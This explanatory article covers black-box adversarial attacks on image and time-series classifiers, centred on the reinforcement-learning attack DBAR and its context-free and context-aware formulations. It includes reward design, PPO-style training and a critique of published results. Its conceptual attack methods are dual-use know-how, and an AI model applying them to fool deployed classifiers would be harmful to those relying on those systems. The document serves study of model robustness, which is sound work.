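# Context-free and context-aware adversarial attacks: fitting a perturbation to one input or learning a policy over many

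## Adversarial examples and the vocabulary of sequential decisions

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output for it. For example, a classifier, which is a model that assigns each input to one class on a fixed list, might label a photograph "panda". An attacker then makes small changes to the photograph's colour values, and the classifier gives it a different label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also introduces the term with a panda, and notes that the original and altered pictures can look identical to the human eye.

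An attacker can find such an alteration in two ways. One is to search for an alteration that works on a single picture, then start again for the next picture. The other is to train a neural network on many pictures until it produces working alterations for new ones. Comparing the two requires some vocabulary from research on adversarial examples and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions and collecting rewards.

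The idea of fooling a classifier predates deep learning. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and then to 2004 papers on linear spam filters. The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who changed a network's predictions with imperceptible alterations to test images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The alterations must be deliberately chosen. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes them as small but "intentionally worst-case" changes that lead the model to give a wrong answer with high confidence. Attackers outside the laboratory often use simpler methods. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages for which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that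 the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

### The size of a perturbation

The benign input, $x$, is the unmodified input the attacker starts from, and the perturbation, $\eta$, is the change the attacker adds to it. The model receives $x + \eta$. Without a limit on $\eta$ the problem is trivial, since the attacker could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a bus. Researchers therefore limit the size of the perturbation, which they measure with a norm, a function that turns a list of changes into one number.

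Two norms matter most. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares and take the root. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single change, whatever happens elsewhere. Suppose a grey picture has three pixels with brightness $(0.20, 0.50, 0.90)$, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the attacker adds $\eta = (0.03, -0.04, 0)$. Then

$$\|\eta\|_2 = \sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.04^2 + 0^2} = 0.05, \qquad \|\eta\|_\infty = 0.04.$$

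If the attacker changes all three pixels by 0.04 instead, the $\ell_\infty$ norm stays at 0.04 and the $\ell_2$ norm rises to about 0.07. So under an $\ell_\infty$ limit the attacker can change every pixel by up to the full limit, while under an $\ell_2$ limit the attacker must choose between many small changes and a few large ones.

The images in CIFAR-10, a common test set of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, allow each number to move by up to 8/255, or about 0.03, a limit they call typical for this data. In their definition $\eta$ is an adversarial perturbation for an input with correct label $y$ if

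$$M(x + \eta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\eta\|_\infty < \epsilon,$$

where $M$ is the label that the model gives and $\epsilon$ is the size limit. Some attackers turn the problem round and look for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake at all. A norm is only a stand-in for what people notice, but it is easy to compute, and everyone can check it.

This definition describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance; for example, the model must label the panda a bus. Targeted attacks are at least as hard, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. For either kind, the attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the target model misclassifies within the stated limits. Researchers normally attack only inputs that the model already classified correctly; otherwise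 the model's own errors would count as successes. A success rate means little without those limits, because a large enough $\epsilon$ gives almost any attack a high one.

### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient of its error. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input value, that give the direction and rate at which the error would change if that value changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all 3,072 slopes for a CIFAR-10 image, and the attacker then moves each value in the direction that increases the error.

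In a black-box attack the attacker has no such access and can only submit inputs and look at what comes back, as a customer of a cloud service would. Each submission is a query. If the answer contains the model's probabilities for the classes, the attack is score-based. If the answer contains only the chosen label, it is decision-based. (A third option is to build a substitute model, attack that with white-box methods and hope that the result also fools the real target. This is a transfer attack, and it works to a degree because different networks share many of their mistakes.)

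In practice, scores give an attacker much more information than labels do. Suppose a small perturbation lowers the probability of "panda" from 0.90 to 0.88. A score-based attacker learns that the change helped and can build on it. A decision-based attacker sees the label "panda" both times and learns almost nothing until a perturbation crosses the boundary where the label changes. Many decision-based attacks therefore start with a large perturbation that already fools the model, then try to shrink it without crossing back over the boundary.

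Black-box attacks are usually compared by the number of queries they make, because queries replace the gradient. The most naive method changes one colour value slightly, queries the model, records the difference and repeats this for every other value. One gradient estimate for a CIFAR-10 image then takes 3,072 queries on top of the first, and an attack may need many estimates. Better methods change all values at once in random directions and average the results, or don't estimate gradients at all. Square Attack, a well-known score-based method, places random coloured squares on the image and keeps those that help. Krone and colleagues measured a median of 67 queries for it against a CIFAR-10 classifier.

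Published query counts vary widely. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that strong score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries where decision-based attacks need thousands, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) puts the upper end for decision-based attacks in the tens of thousands. NIST says that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. These figures come from different models and perturbation size limits, so they are useful only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

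An attacker has several reasons to limit the number of queries. A web service may charge for each one. The queries in one attack are usually near-copies of one another, so a defender who keeps a log can look for that pattern. Queries also take time, because the attacker often has to wait for one answer before choosing the next query. If a service takes a tenth of a second to reply, a thousand queries in a row take 100 seconds. Experimenters therefore set a query budget as well as a size limit. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts an attack as failed if it uses the whole budget without finding an adversarial example. Krone and colleagues stop at 10,000 queries and, like many others, average the query count over successful attacks only. This average can make an attack look more efficient than it is if it succeeds quickly on easy images and fails on the rest, so the success rate and the query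 count have to be read together.

### An attack as a series of decisions

An attacker who tries an input, observes the model's output and tries again is making sequential decisions, and reinforcement learning has standard terms for them. *Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand et al., 2025) describes a score-based attack on CIFAR-10 images that illustrates every term.

The *state* is the information the attacker uses to choose an action. In this attack, it consists of the picture in its current form, its true label and the model's current scores. The *action* is the attacker's next step, which here is to pick five of the 3,072 colour values and change each by at most 0.05. The *reward* is a number that grades the action. In one version of the attack, it is the fall in the logarithm of the probability the model gives the true label. If that probability drops from 0.90 to 0.60, the reward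 is $\ln 0.90 - \ln 0.60 \approx 0.41$.

The *transition rule* determines the next state after the attacker acts. Here it first brings the altered picture back within the size limit if necessary, then keeps the alteration only if the probability of the true label fell. If the second action would push the probability back up from 0.60 to 0.65, the rule discards the change, the reward is zero, and the picture stays the same. If the third action then lowers the probability to 0.35, the reward is about 0.54. If another class now has a probability above 0.35, the model's answer has changed and the attack has succeeded.

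That run, from the benign picture to the model's mistake, is one *episode*. An episode also ends, in failure, when the attacker reaches a maximum number of steps. The rewards in the example add up to about 0.94, the total fall in the logarithm of the true label's probability as it drops from 0.90 to 0.35. Maximizing the total reward over an episode therefore also means making that probability as low as possible. Many methods multiply rewards by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay, so the attacker also gains by being quick.

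A *policy* is the attacker's rule for choosing actions, and is often a neural network. It usually gives a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action, so that the attacker keeps trying different ones. The usual notation is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$.

The set of states, the set of actions, the transition rule and the reward together make up a *Markov decision process*. The transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that state $s'$ comes next after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything from the past that affects what happens next. This condition is easy to break by accident. For example, the attack just described limits how far the current picture can be from the original, so strictly the state should include both.

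### When actions do not affect what comes next

In that attack, a good third action depends on what the first two did to the picture. Many problems lack this dependence. In a *bandit* problem, the learner chooses an action, receives a reward and then faces the same choice again. The name comes from slot machines, where one pull of the arm does not change the machine for the next. An attack has this form if the attacker always returns to the benign picture and tests a complete new perturbation on it. Krone and colleagues set up their attack this way, with a transition rule that returns the same image with probability 1, so they end each episode after one step. The attacker does not need to plan ahead and only has to find the perturbation that gives the highest immediate reward.

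In a *contextual bandit*, the learner also sees a context before each choice. The best action may depend on that context, but the action still has no influence on which context comes next. For an attacker, the context is the picture. For example, a stream might be half animals and half vehicles, with only two perturbations available to the attacker. The first fools the model on 80% of the animals and 20% of the vehicles, and the second on 30% of the animals and 70% of the vehicles. An attacker who cannot see the picture fools the model on 50% of the pictures with either perturbation. An attacker who looks first, and uses the first perturbation on animals and the second on vehicles, fools it on 75%. In this literature, the blind attacker's best fixed choice is called a universal perturbation, meaning one perturbation for many inputs, chosen without looking at the current one.

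### How a policy learns from rewards

A policy-gradient method improves a policy by trial and error. The attacker samples an action from the policy, observes the reward and adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. With perturbation $\eta$, input $x$, reward $r$ and a small step size $\alpha$, the basic update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, r \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\eta \mid x),$$

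where the gradient term points in the direction that would make $\eta$ more probable. Suppose the policy for one pixel is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, and the attacker draws a change of $+0.03$. With a reward of 1 and a step size of 0.0001, the update moves the mean to 0.0075, towards the change that worked; with a reward of $-1$ it moves the mean equally far the other way. The gradient here belongs to the attacker's own policy. The target model contributes only the number $r$, which is why the method works on a black box, even one that returns nothing but labels.

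The resulting updates are noisy. If the attacker changes 3,072 values at once and gets back one number, that number gives very little information about which changes helped, so the attacker has to average over many samples. When all rewards are positive, the update also makes every sampled action more likely, including the poor ones. An *actor-critic* method partly addresses these problems by training a *critic* alongside the policy, which is called the *actor*. The critic estimates the reward to expect, and the attacker subtracts this estimate from the reward received and uses the difference in the update. If the estimate is 0.8, an action that earns 1 becomes slightly more likely, while one that earns 0.5 becomes less likely even though its reward is positive.

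A critic can also reduce the number of queries directly. Krone and colleagues train theirs to predict the reward of any given perturbation, and train the actor on those predictions instead of the real model's responses. They update the actor 120 times for each query to the target, so the attack uses more computation, which is plentiful, and fewer queries. These updates help only if the critic's predictions are accurate, and the critic has to learn from real queries.

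### Starting afresh or carrying something over

This machinery works equally well for an attacker with one picture or ten thousand, but researchers disagree about whether the attacker should solve each input afresh or learn something that carries over to the next. Domico and colleagues criticize most existing attacks as "stateless" because they treat each input as a separate problem, so the attacker doesn't improve with experience. Krone and colleagues note that their formulation could train one agent for many images, but they train a new agent for every image because they think a black-box attack should normally work on each input independently, with few queries and no training beforehand. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Distributional Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attack with Reinforcement Learning*, built both kinds, calling the one that solves each input afresh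 context-free and the one that carries learning over context-aware.

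## The two formulations as first defined

Huang and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology named the two kinds of attack in a paper released in November 2022 and published the following year in the ICONIP 2022 proceedings. They call their method DBAR, for Decision-based Black-box Attack with Reinforcement learning.

Most decision-based attacks of the time estimated a gradient from the model's labels for many slightly different pictures. Huang and colleagues objected that this takes too many queries to work in real time, and that the resulting perturbations fit one model and one picture so closely that they rarely fool a second model. DBAR uses rewards instead of an estimated gradient and outputs a probability distribution over perturbations, from which the attacker can draw as many as they like.

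### The objective, the policy and the reward

For a benign input $x$, a good distribution produces perturbations that are small and that usually change the model's label. Huang and colleagues write this as

$$\min_\theta \Big( \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \pi_\theta} \|\eta\|_\infty \; - \; \Pr_{\eta \sim \pi_\theta}\big[M(x+\eta) \neq M(x)\big] \Big).$$

The first term is the average size of a perturbation drawn from the policy $\pi_\theta$, and the second is the probability that such a perturbation changes the label. A larger $\lambda$ makes size count more relative to that probability. Suppose one policy draws perturbations of size 0.10 that succeed 90% of the time, and another draws perturbations of size 0.05 that succeed 75% of the time. Lower scores are better. With $\lambda = 2$ the policies score $-0.70$ and $-0.65$, so the one with larger perturbations is better. With $\lambda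 = 5$ they score $-0.40$ and $-0.50$, so the one with smaller perturbations is better.

The policy is a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the input:

$$\pi_\theta(\eta \mid x) = \mathcal{N}\big(\eta;\; \mu_\theta(x),\; \mathrm{diag}(\Sigma_\theta(x))\big).$$

A neural network takes the image as input and outputs a mean and a variance for each colour value, which is 6,144 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. "Diag" means that the attacker draws the change to each colour value independently.

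Training starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each of 3,072 random changes, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the size of the largest change, which is typically about 3.7 standard deviations from the mean, or 1.85 here, so the first perturbations hide the picture in noise. To bring the norm below 0.04 with the means still at 0, training would have to cut the standard deviation to about 0.011. DBAR therefore starts with a large perturbation and shrinks it, as many other decision-based attacks do.

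The objective itself is awkward to optimise, because the attacker sees one label at a time and not a probability. Huang and colleagues therefore give each perturbation its own reward:

$$r(x, \eta) = \begin{cases} +1/\|\eta\|_\infty & \text{if } M(x+\eta) \neq M(x), \\ -1/\|\eta\|_\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A perturbation of size 0.10 receives a reward of 10 if it changes the label and $-10$ if it does not. At size 0.05, the rewards are 20 and $-20$. After a success, the attacker can earn more by shrinking the perturbation. After a failure, the attacker can reduce the penalty by enlarging it, which also makes success more likely. For a targeted attack, only perturbations that produce the chosen label earn the positive reward. The reward contains no $\lambda$, so the attacker can no longer choose how to weigh size against success.

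### One rule apart

Both attacks use this policy and this reward. In both, the state is a benign picture and the action is a complete perturbation. Huang and colleagues change only the transition rule:

$$\text{context-free: } x_{t+1} = x_0, \qquad\qquad \text{context-aware: } x_{t+1} \sim D,$$

where $x_0$ is the one picture under attack and $D$ stands for random sampling from a collection of pictures.

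Suppose the collection contains a panda, a bus and a cat. A context-free attacker picks the panda, perturbs it, collects the reward and gets the unmodified panda back, then repeats this thousands of times. A context-aware attacker perturbs the panda once and may then get the bus, the cat or the panda again. The perturbation does not influence which picture comes next in either case, so both are bandit problems even though they are framed as longer episodes.

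Context-free training gives the attacker a distribution of perturbations for one image, and the attacker must train again to attack another. Context-aware training produces a network that takes any image of the right format and returns a distribution of perturbations for it without querying the target model.

### Names that are easy to misread

A context-free attacker tailors its attack to one picture. The attack is "context-free" only in the sense that the picture never changes, so the policy never has to distinguish one picture from another.

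Unlike a context-free perturbation, a universal perturbation does not depend on its input. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as "input-agnostic". To attack the panda and the bus, a context-free attacker trains two policies, one for each picture. A context-aware attacker trains one policy that produces a different perturbation for each picture. An attacker with a universal perturbation adds the same change to both.

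Huang and colleagues use "universal" in their title to mean that DBAR works on any input that is a list of numbers, whether the numbers describe an image or a time series. They also apply the word to two white-box attacks that compute a new perturbation for every input. Their paper contains no universal perturbation in the usual sense.

"Context-aware" has yet another meaning in research on object detectors, which are models that find and label every object in a scene. There, an object's context is the other objects around it. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (2021) describes attacks that alter the labels of several objects together, using knowledge of which kinds of object appear side by side and their usual positions and sizes. In *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022), the term describes the detector, which checks for combinations of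 labels that do not belong together. If an attacker changes a crosswalk's label to "boat" in a street scene, the check can detect the mismatch, so the attack counts as successful only if the new label also fits the rest of the scene. Neither meaning concerns whether the attacker trains on one input or many.

### The training algorithm

Both attacks use the same algorithm, which trains an actor and a critic. These two networks have the same architecture except for their output layers. Each iteration has two phases.

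In the collecting phase, the attacker draws a perturbation from the actor's distribution for the current picture, adds it, queries the target and computes the reward. The attacker also records how probable that perturbation was under the policy. The transition rule then supplies the next picture, and the attacker repeats this until there are $M$ samples. (This $M$ is a count and has nothing to do with the model $M$.)

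In the learning phase, the attacker goes through the samples $K$ times in batches of $L$. It updates the actor using the advantage $A$, the reward minus the critic's estimate, and updates the critic to reduce the squared error of its estimates. This phase needs no queries. In the main experiments $K$ and $L$ are both 10, which gives one update of each network per query, far fewer than in the attack by Krone and colleagues.

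Huang and colleagues derive the actor's update from the policy-gradient rule in the previous section. They start with the total reward over a sequence of steps and drop every term that links one step to another, because the reward at each step depends only on that step's perturbation. This leaves the same rule, summed over the samples.

That rule is valid only for perturbations drawn from the current policy. After one update the samples are already slightly out of date, and the attacker wants to use them ten times. Importance sampling corrects for this. It weights each sample by the ratio

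$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(\eta \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(\eta \mid x)},$$

the probability of the perturbation under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The correction becomes unreliable when the two policies drift apart, so the attacker also has to limit how far each round of learning can go.

For that limit, DBAR borrows from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the widely used method PPO. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) writes out its objective in one line, which in the notation here is the average of

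$$\min\big(wA,\; \mathrm{clip}(w, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. Once a good perturbation has become $1+\epsilon$ times as probable as before, making it even more probable brings no further gain. This $\epsilon$ limits the change in the policy, not the size of the perturbation. DBAR uses $\epsilon = 0.02$, which is a tight limit for a picture because the ratio combines the changes in all 3,072 colour values. At a standard deviation of 0.5, moving every mean by 0.001 typically changes the ratio by about 11%.

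The formula that Huang and colleagues print isn't quite the same as PPO's. They take the minimum first and multiply by the advantage afterwards:

$$\min\big(w,\; \mathrm{clip}(w, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\big)\cdot A.$$

The two formulas agree when the advantage is positive but behave in opposite ways when it is negative. For example, a perturbation might have an advantage of $-5$. If learning has mistakenly made it 10% more probable, PPO's formula gives $-5.5$ and pushes the probability back down, while DBAR's stays constant at $-5.1$ and does not correct the mistake. If learning has instead made it 10% less probable, PPO's formula stays constant at $-4.9$ and stops lowering the probability, while DBAR's gives $-4.5$ and keeps lowering it without limit.

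This may be an error only in the printed algorithm, not in the program they ran. The printed algorithm has at least one other error, since it does not store the perturbations, which the learning phase needs to recalculate their probabilities. Anyone who reimplements DBAR has to decide which version to follow.

Huang and colleagues also varied the settings of the context-free attack. Larger values of $K$ made training converge in fewer iterations, but each iteration took longer. Smaller batches made training slower and less stable. The initial standard deviation mattered most for whether the attack worked. If it is too small, the first perturbations all fail, and the attacker struggles to find a successful one to build on.

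### How the reward trades success for size

Huang and colleagues do not work out which policy their reward favours, but a short calculation from their formula gives a good idea. Suppose every perturbation that the policy draws has the same size $s$ and succeeds with probability $p$. The average reward is then

$$p \cdot \frac{1}{s} - (1-p) \cdot \frac{1}{s} = \frac{2p-1}{s}.$$

Of the two policies from the beginning of this section, the one whose perturbations have size 0.10 and succeed 90% of the time earns $0.8/0.10 = 8$ on average. The one whose perturbations have size 0.05 and succeed 75% of the time earns $0.5/0.05 = 10$. So training pushes the policy towards the smaller perturbations, even though they fail two and a half times as often.

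More generally, halving the perturbation size raises the average reward whenever the new success rate is above $p/2 + 1/4$. A policy that always succeeds gains by halving its perturbations as long as it still succeeds more than 75% of the time. From 75%, halving again raises the average reward as long as the success rate stays above 62.5%. Below 50%, the incentive reverses because the average reward is negative and larger perturbations bring it closer to zero.

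Whether a policy gives up success in exchange for smaller perturbations depends on how steeply the success rate falls as perturbations shrink. If halving the size also halved the success rate, from 90% to 45%, the policy would do worse by making the trade. The trade helps when shrinking the perturbations barely lowers the success rate. This is common when the success rate is near its maximum, because perturbations well above the size needed add little to it.

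Suppose the model mislabels one picture after a perturbation of size 0.02 and another only after one of size 0.20. Success on the easy picture gives a reward of 50, and success on the hard one gives 5. A single network that has to attack thousands of pictures therefore gets most of its reward by perfecting its attacks on the easy ones.

This fits what Huang and colleagues saw in context-aware training. As training went on, the success rate fell, while the rewards rose because the perturbations shrank. They call the fall "not significant" and suggest giving successful attacks more weight in the reward. That could work, depending on how it is done. Tripling the reward for a success without changing the penalty would make the problem worse, because the policy with 90% success would then earn 26 on average and the one with 75% would earn 40. Adding 30 points for every success, whatever the perturbation's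 size, would instead bring the averages to 35 and 32.5, so the policy with the higher success rate would earn more. Tripling the penalty for a failure would also put that policy ahead.

### Results on one input at a time

Huang and colleagues tested the context-free attack on 1,000 correctly classified images from each of four datasets of labelled photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), STL10 and Caltech101. The targets were ResNet20, a small network with about 270,000 parameters, and VGG11, which has about 9.8 million. Each attack was limited to 20,000 queries and counted as successful if it changed the label with a perturbation no larger than 10/255, or about 0.04.

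The comparison uses two well-known decision-based attacks, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduces Boundary Attack and describes it as the first effective attack of its kind on general models and complex data. It starts from a heavily altered picture that already fools the model, takes random steps that bring the picture closer to the original, and keeps only the steps after which the model is still wrong. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduces HopSkipJump, which estimates a direction for each step instead of stepping at random. It finds a point on the boundary where the label changes, queries many random points around it, and combines their labels into an estimate of the gradient's direction. After a step in that direction, it returns to the boundary and repeats the process.

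| Dataset | Target | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | Context-free DBAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 71% | 78% | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet20 | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG11 | 63% | 80% | 84% |
| STL10 | ResNet20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| STL10 | VGG11 | 59% | 90% | 78% |
| Caltech101 | ResNet20 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Caltech101 | VGG11 | 51% | 80% | 82% |

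DBAR has the highest success rate in four of the eight rows and ties for it in three. It loses on STL10 with VGG11, where HopSkipJump succeeds on 90% of the images and DBAR on 78%. Huang and colleagues think the initial standard deviation was probably too small for that dataset, so the attack never finds its first success. Some of DBAR's leads are slim, and with 1,000 images and one random seed, a difference of one or two points could easily be chance.

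The comparison also favours DBAR because the table scores every attack by the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which DBAR is rewarded for minimising. Chen and colleagues note that Boundary Attack was designed only for the $\ell_2$ norm. HopSkipJump has a version for each norm, but Huang and colleagues ran it with a software package's default settings and do not state which version they used.

The 100% rows don't distinguish the attacks, because 0.04 is a generous limit for a small ResNet. In Chen and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer ResNet, the $\ell_\infty$ version of HopSkipJump reached a median perturbation of 0.023 after 1,000 queries and 0.005 after 20,000. Boundary Attack reached 0.019 after 20,000 queries.

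The results also don't show that DBAR needs fewer queries, although high query counts were one of the two complaints that motivated it. All three attacks had the same query limit, and Huang and colleagues do not report how many queries each needed to succeed. Later work has concentrated on reducing that number. *ADBA* (2024) describes a label-only attack that saves queries by comparing two directions without locating the boundary exactly in either. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps reinforcement learning but uses a state that tracks the progress of the search. Krone and colleagues criticize DBAR for using a general-purpose learning algorithm that ignores the special structure of the problem. Their own attack needs an average of 107 queries on CIFAR-10, though their attacker also sees the model's scores.

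### Time series and transfer between models

To support the claim that DBAR works on any kind of data, Huang and colleagues also attacked a time-series classifier on ten public datasets, with a size limit of 0.1. They compared DBAR with two white-box attacks: FGSM, which takes one step along the gradient, and BIM, which takes many small ones. DBAR had the highest success rate on six datasets, tied on one and lost on three. Its success rate was 100% on a dataset of electrical devices, where BIM's was 58%, and 64% on DistalAge, where BIM's was 79%.

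These results show that the formulation works on other data, but they are a poor measure of the attacks' strength. Huang and colleagues removed the query limit here and raised the initial standard deviation to 80 so that DBAR would find its first success. On the Diatom dataset, DBAR succeeded on 41% of the inputs and both white-box attacks succeeded on none. An attacker who knows the whole model can always run a black-box attack too, so the zeros reflect the weakness of those two methods at their default settings, not the limits of white-box access.

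The transfer results look more favourable to DBAR. Huang and colleagues tested the perturbations made for each network on the other. On CIFAR-10, DBAR's perturbations for VGG11 fooled ResNet20 36% of the time, against 10% for both Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. Perturbations made for ResNet20 fooled VGG11 13% of the time with DBAR and 4% with either of the other attacks. On CIFAR-100, DBAR's perturbations for VGG11 fooled ResNet20 45% of the time, against 14% for Boundary Attack and 9% for HopSkipJump. From ResNet20 to VGG11, the rates were 24% for DBAR and 14% for each of the others.

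DBAR's perturbations may transfer better because they tend to land further past the boundary. HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack both finish as close to the boundary as they can, where a slightly different model will often still give the right label, while DBAR has to find a whole region in which random draws fool the model. But DBAR's perturbations may also be larger as a result, and Huang and colleagues do not report the sizes of the perturbations they transferred. If DBAR's were near the limit of 0.04 and HopSkipJump's near the 0.005 that Chen and colleagues measured, the difference in size could account for much of the gap. A fair test would enlarge the perturbations from all three attacks to the same size before trying them on the second model.

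### Results on many inputs

There is much less evidence for the context-aware attack. Huang and colleagues trained it against ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. After 60 iterations, perturbations drawn from the policy succeeded about 50% of the time on CIFAR-10 and about 60% on CIFAR-100. The perturbations were larger at the beginning of training, and they think this was most likely because different images pulled the shared network in different directions.

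The higher rate on CIFAR-100 does not mean that the policy learned more there, because ResNet20's predictions are probably easier to change on that dataset. The model labels only 66% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, against 91% for CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes.

The reward can explain why the success rate fell during training, but it can't by itself explain a rate as low as 50%. If all perturbations had the same size, a policy that succeeded half the time would earn an average reward of zero, and it could earn more with larger perturbations. Either the perturbations varied a lot in size from picture to picture and were small on the pictures where the policy could succeed, or the policy was still far from the best one available.

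These rates are also not comparable to the 100% that the context-free attack reached on the same network and dataset, because Huang and colleagues do not state in the text what perturbation size they used or whether the limit of 0.04 applied. The total number of samples used in training is also unknown, because it is 60 times the number per iteration, which they do not report.

They claim that the trained policy can attack in real time. Their main argument is that the attacker runs one network once, draws a perturbation and adds it, with no queries. This is sound, but they did not measure how long the attack takes. The actor is a ResNet, so producing the perturbation may take about as long as the target needs to classify the picture. That is probably fast enough for single photographs. For a microphone or a video camera, whether it is fast enough depends on how quickly the input arrives and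 how much of it the attacker must see before acting.

A more serious gap is that Huang and colleagues do not mention a held-out test set of pictures not used in training. An attacker wants a context-aware policy because it should work on new inputs. A network trained repeatedly on the same pictures might instead have memorised a perturbation for each one, and its success rate in training could be just as high.

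They also did not compare the policy with a universal perturbation, although a label-only method for building one had been described two years earlier. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) builds a single perturbation from the labels that the target returns, without a substitute model, and aims it at test images that were not used to build it. If such a perturbation of the same size also fooled ResNet20 on half of the CIFAR-10 images, the context-aware policy would gain nothing from adapting to each image, because its network could reach the same 50% by returning nearly the same perturbation every time.

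## What the transition rule changes

Most problems in reinforcement learning involve delayed consequences. A chess player may sacrifice a queen and win because of it ten moves later, so a program learning chess has to work out which earlier moves led to the win. The two attacks that Huang and colleagues define have no delayed consequences, because the perturbation never influences which picture comes next. The transition rule only determines how many pictures one policy has to work on.

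### Why the number of steps drops out

Let $D$ be the distribution that the next picture comes from. In the context-aware attack, $D$ covers the whole collection of pictures. In the context-free attack, it puts probability 1 on the picture $x_0$. Both transition rules then have the same form,

$$P(x' \mid x, \eta) = D(x'),$$

and neither the current picture nor the perturbation appears on the right. Zanette and Brunskill (2018), in *Problem Dependent Reinforcement Learning Bounds Which Can Identify Bandit Structure in MDPs*, use this condition to pick out contextual bandits from the larger family of Markov decision processes.

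The return is the total reward over an episode. If the first picture also comes from $D$, the expected return over $T$ steps is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, \eta_t)\Big] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[r(x_t, \eta_t)\big] = T \cdot J(\pi), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; \eta \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, \eta)\big].$$

The first equality holds because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The second holds because the picture at every step has the distribution $D$, whatever the attacker did before, and the attacker uses the same policy throughout. A policy that averages 8 per step averages 80 over ten steps, and one that averages 10 per step averages 100, so the second is better regardless of the number of steps.

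Discounting doesn't change which policy is better either. If the attacker multiplies rewards by $\gamma$ for each step of delay, the factor $T$ becomes $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten steps, that is about 6.5, so the two policies have returns of about 52 and 65. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes discounting as a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the process ends after each step. In these attacks, an early end reduces every policy's return by the same proportion.

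The best policy is therefore greedy, picking the perturbation with the highest immediate reward for each picture. Zanette and Brunskill also show that if each reward lies between 0 and 1, the best and worst starting states in a general decision process can differ in value by as much as the number of steps. In a contextual bandit they differ by at most 1, because a mistake lowers only the current reward and cannot lead to a run of bad states.

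The same independence simplifies learning. The general policy-gradient formula multiplies the gradient term for each action by the total reward of the episode. Over ten steps, this gives 100 products, 90 of which pair a perturbation with the reward from a different step. In these attacks, all 90 average to zero and add only noise, so Huang and colleagues can drop them. If actions had delayed effects, the attacker could drop only the 45 products that pair a perturbation with an earlier reward, because the other 45 would carry information about those effects.

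### A bandit and a contextual bandit

The whole problem therefore fits in one step. The context-free attack is a bandit with continuous actions, like a slot machine with one arm for every possible perturbation. The context-aware attack is a contextual bandit, which Gazi and colleagues define as a Markov decision process whose episodes last one step. Their causal diagram for it is the same as for a general Markov decision process, except that it has no arrow from the action to the next state.

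A policy trained on only one picture doesn't need an input. Krone and colleagues removed the picture from both their actor and their critic, so their actor is a list of means and spreads. DBAR's actor is a neural network that receives the same picture at every step of the context-free attack.

One-step episodes also simplify the critic. Krone and colleagues adapted soft actor-critic, a general-purpose algorithm whose critic estimates the total of all future rewards. The critic's training target normally includes its own estimate for the next state, so implementations usually keep a slowly changing copy of the critic to stabilise training. In a one-step episode, the single reward is the whole return, so they need no copy. Their critic is an ordinary regression model with a single hidden layer of six units.

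In a context-aware attack, both networks need the picture as input. The critic in DBAR estimates the average reward for each picture, which matters when some pictures are much easier to attack than others. A perturbation with a reward of 30 is poor for an easy picture that averages 40, but one with a reward of 5 is good for a hard picture that averages 3. If the attacker subtracted the same number from both rewards, the update would favour the poor perturbation over the good one.

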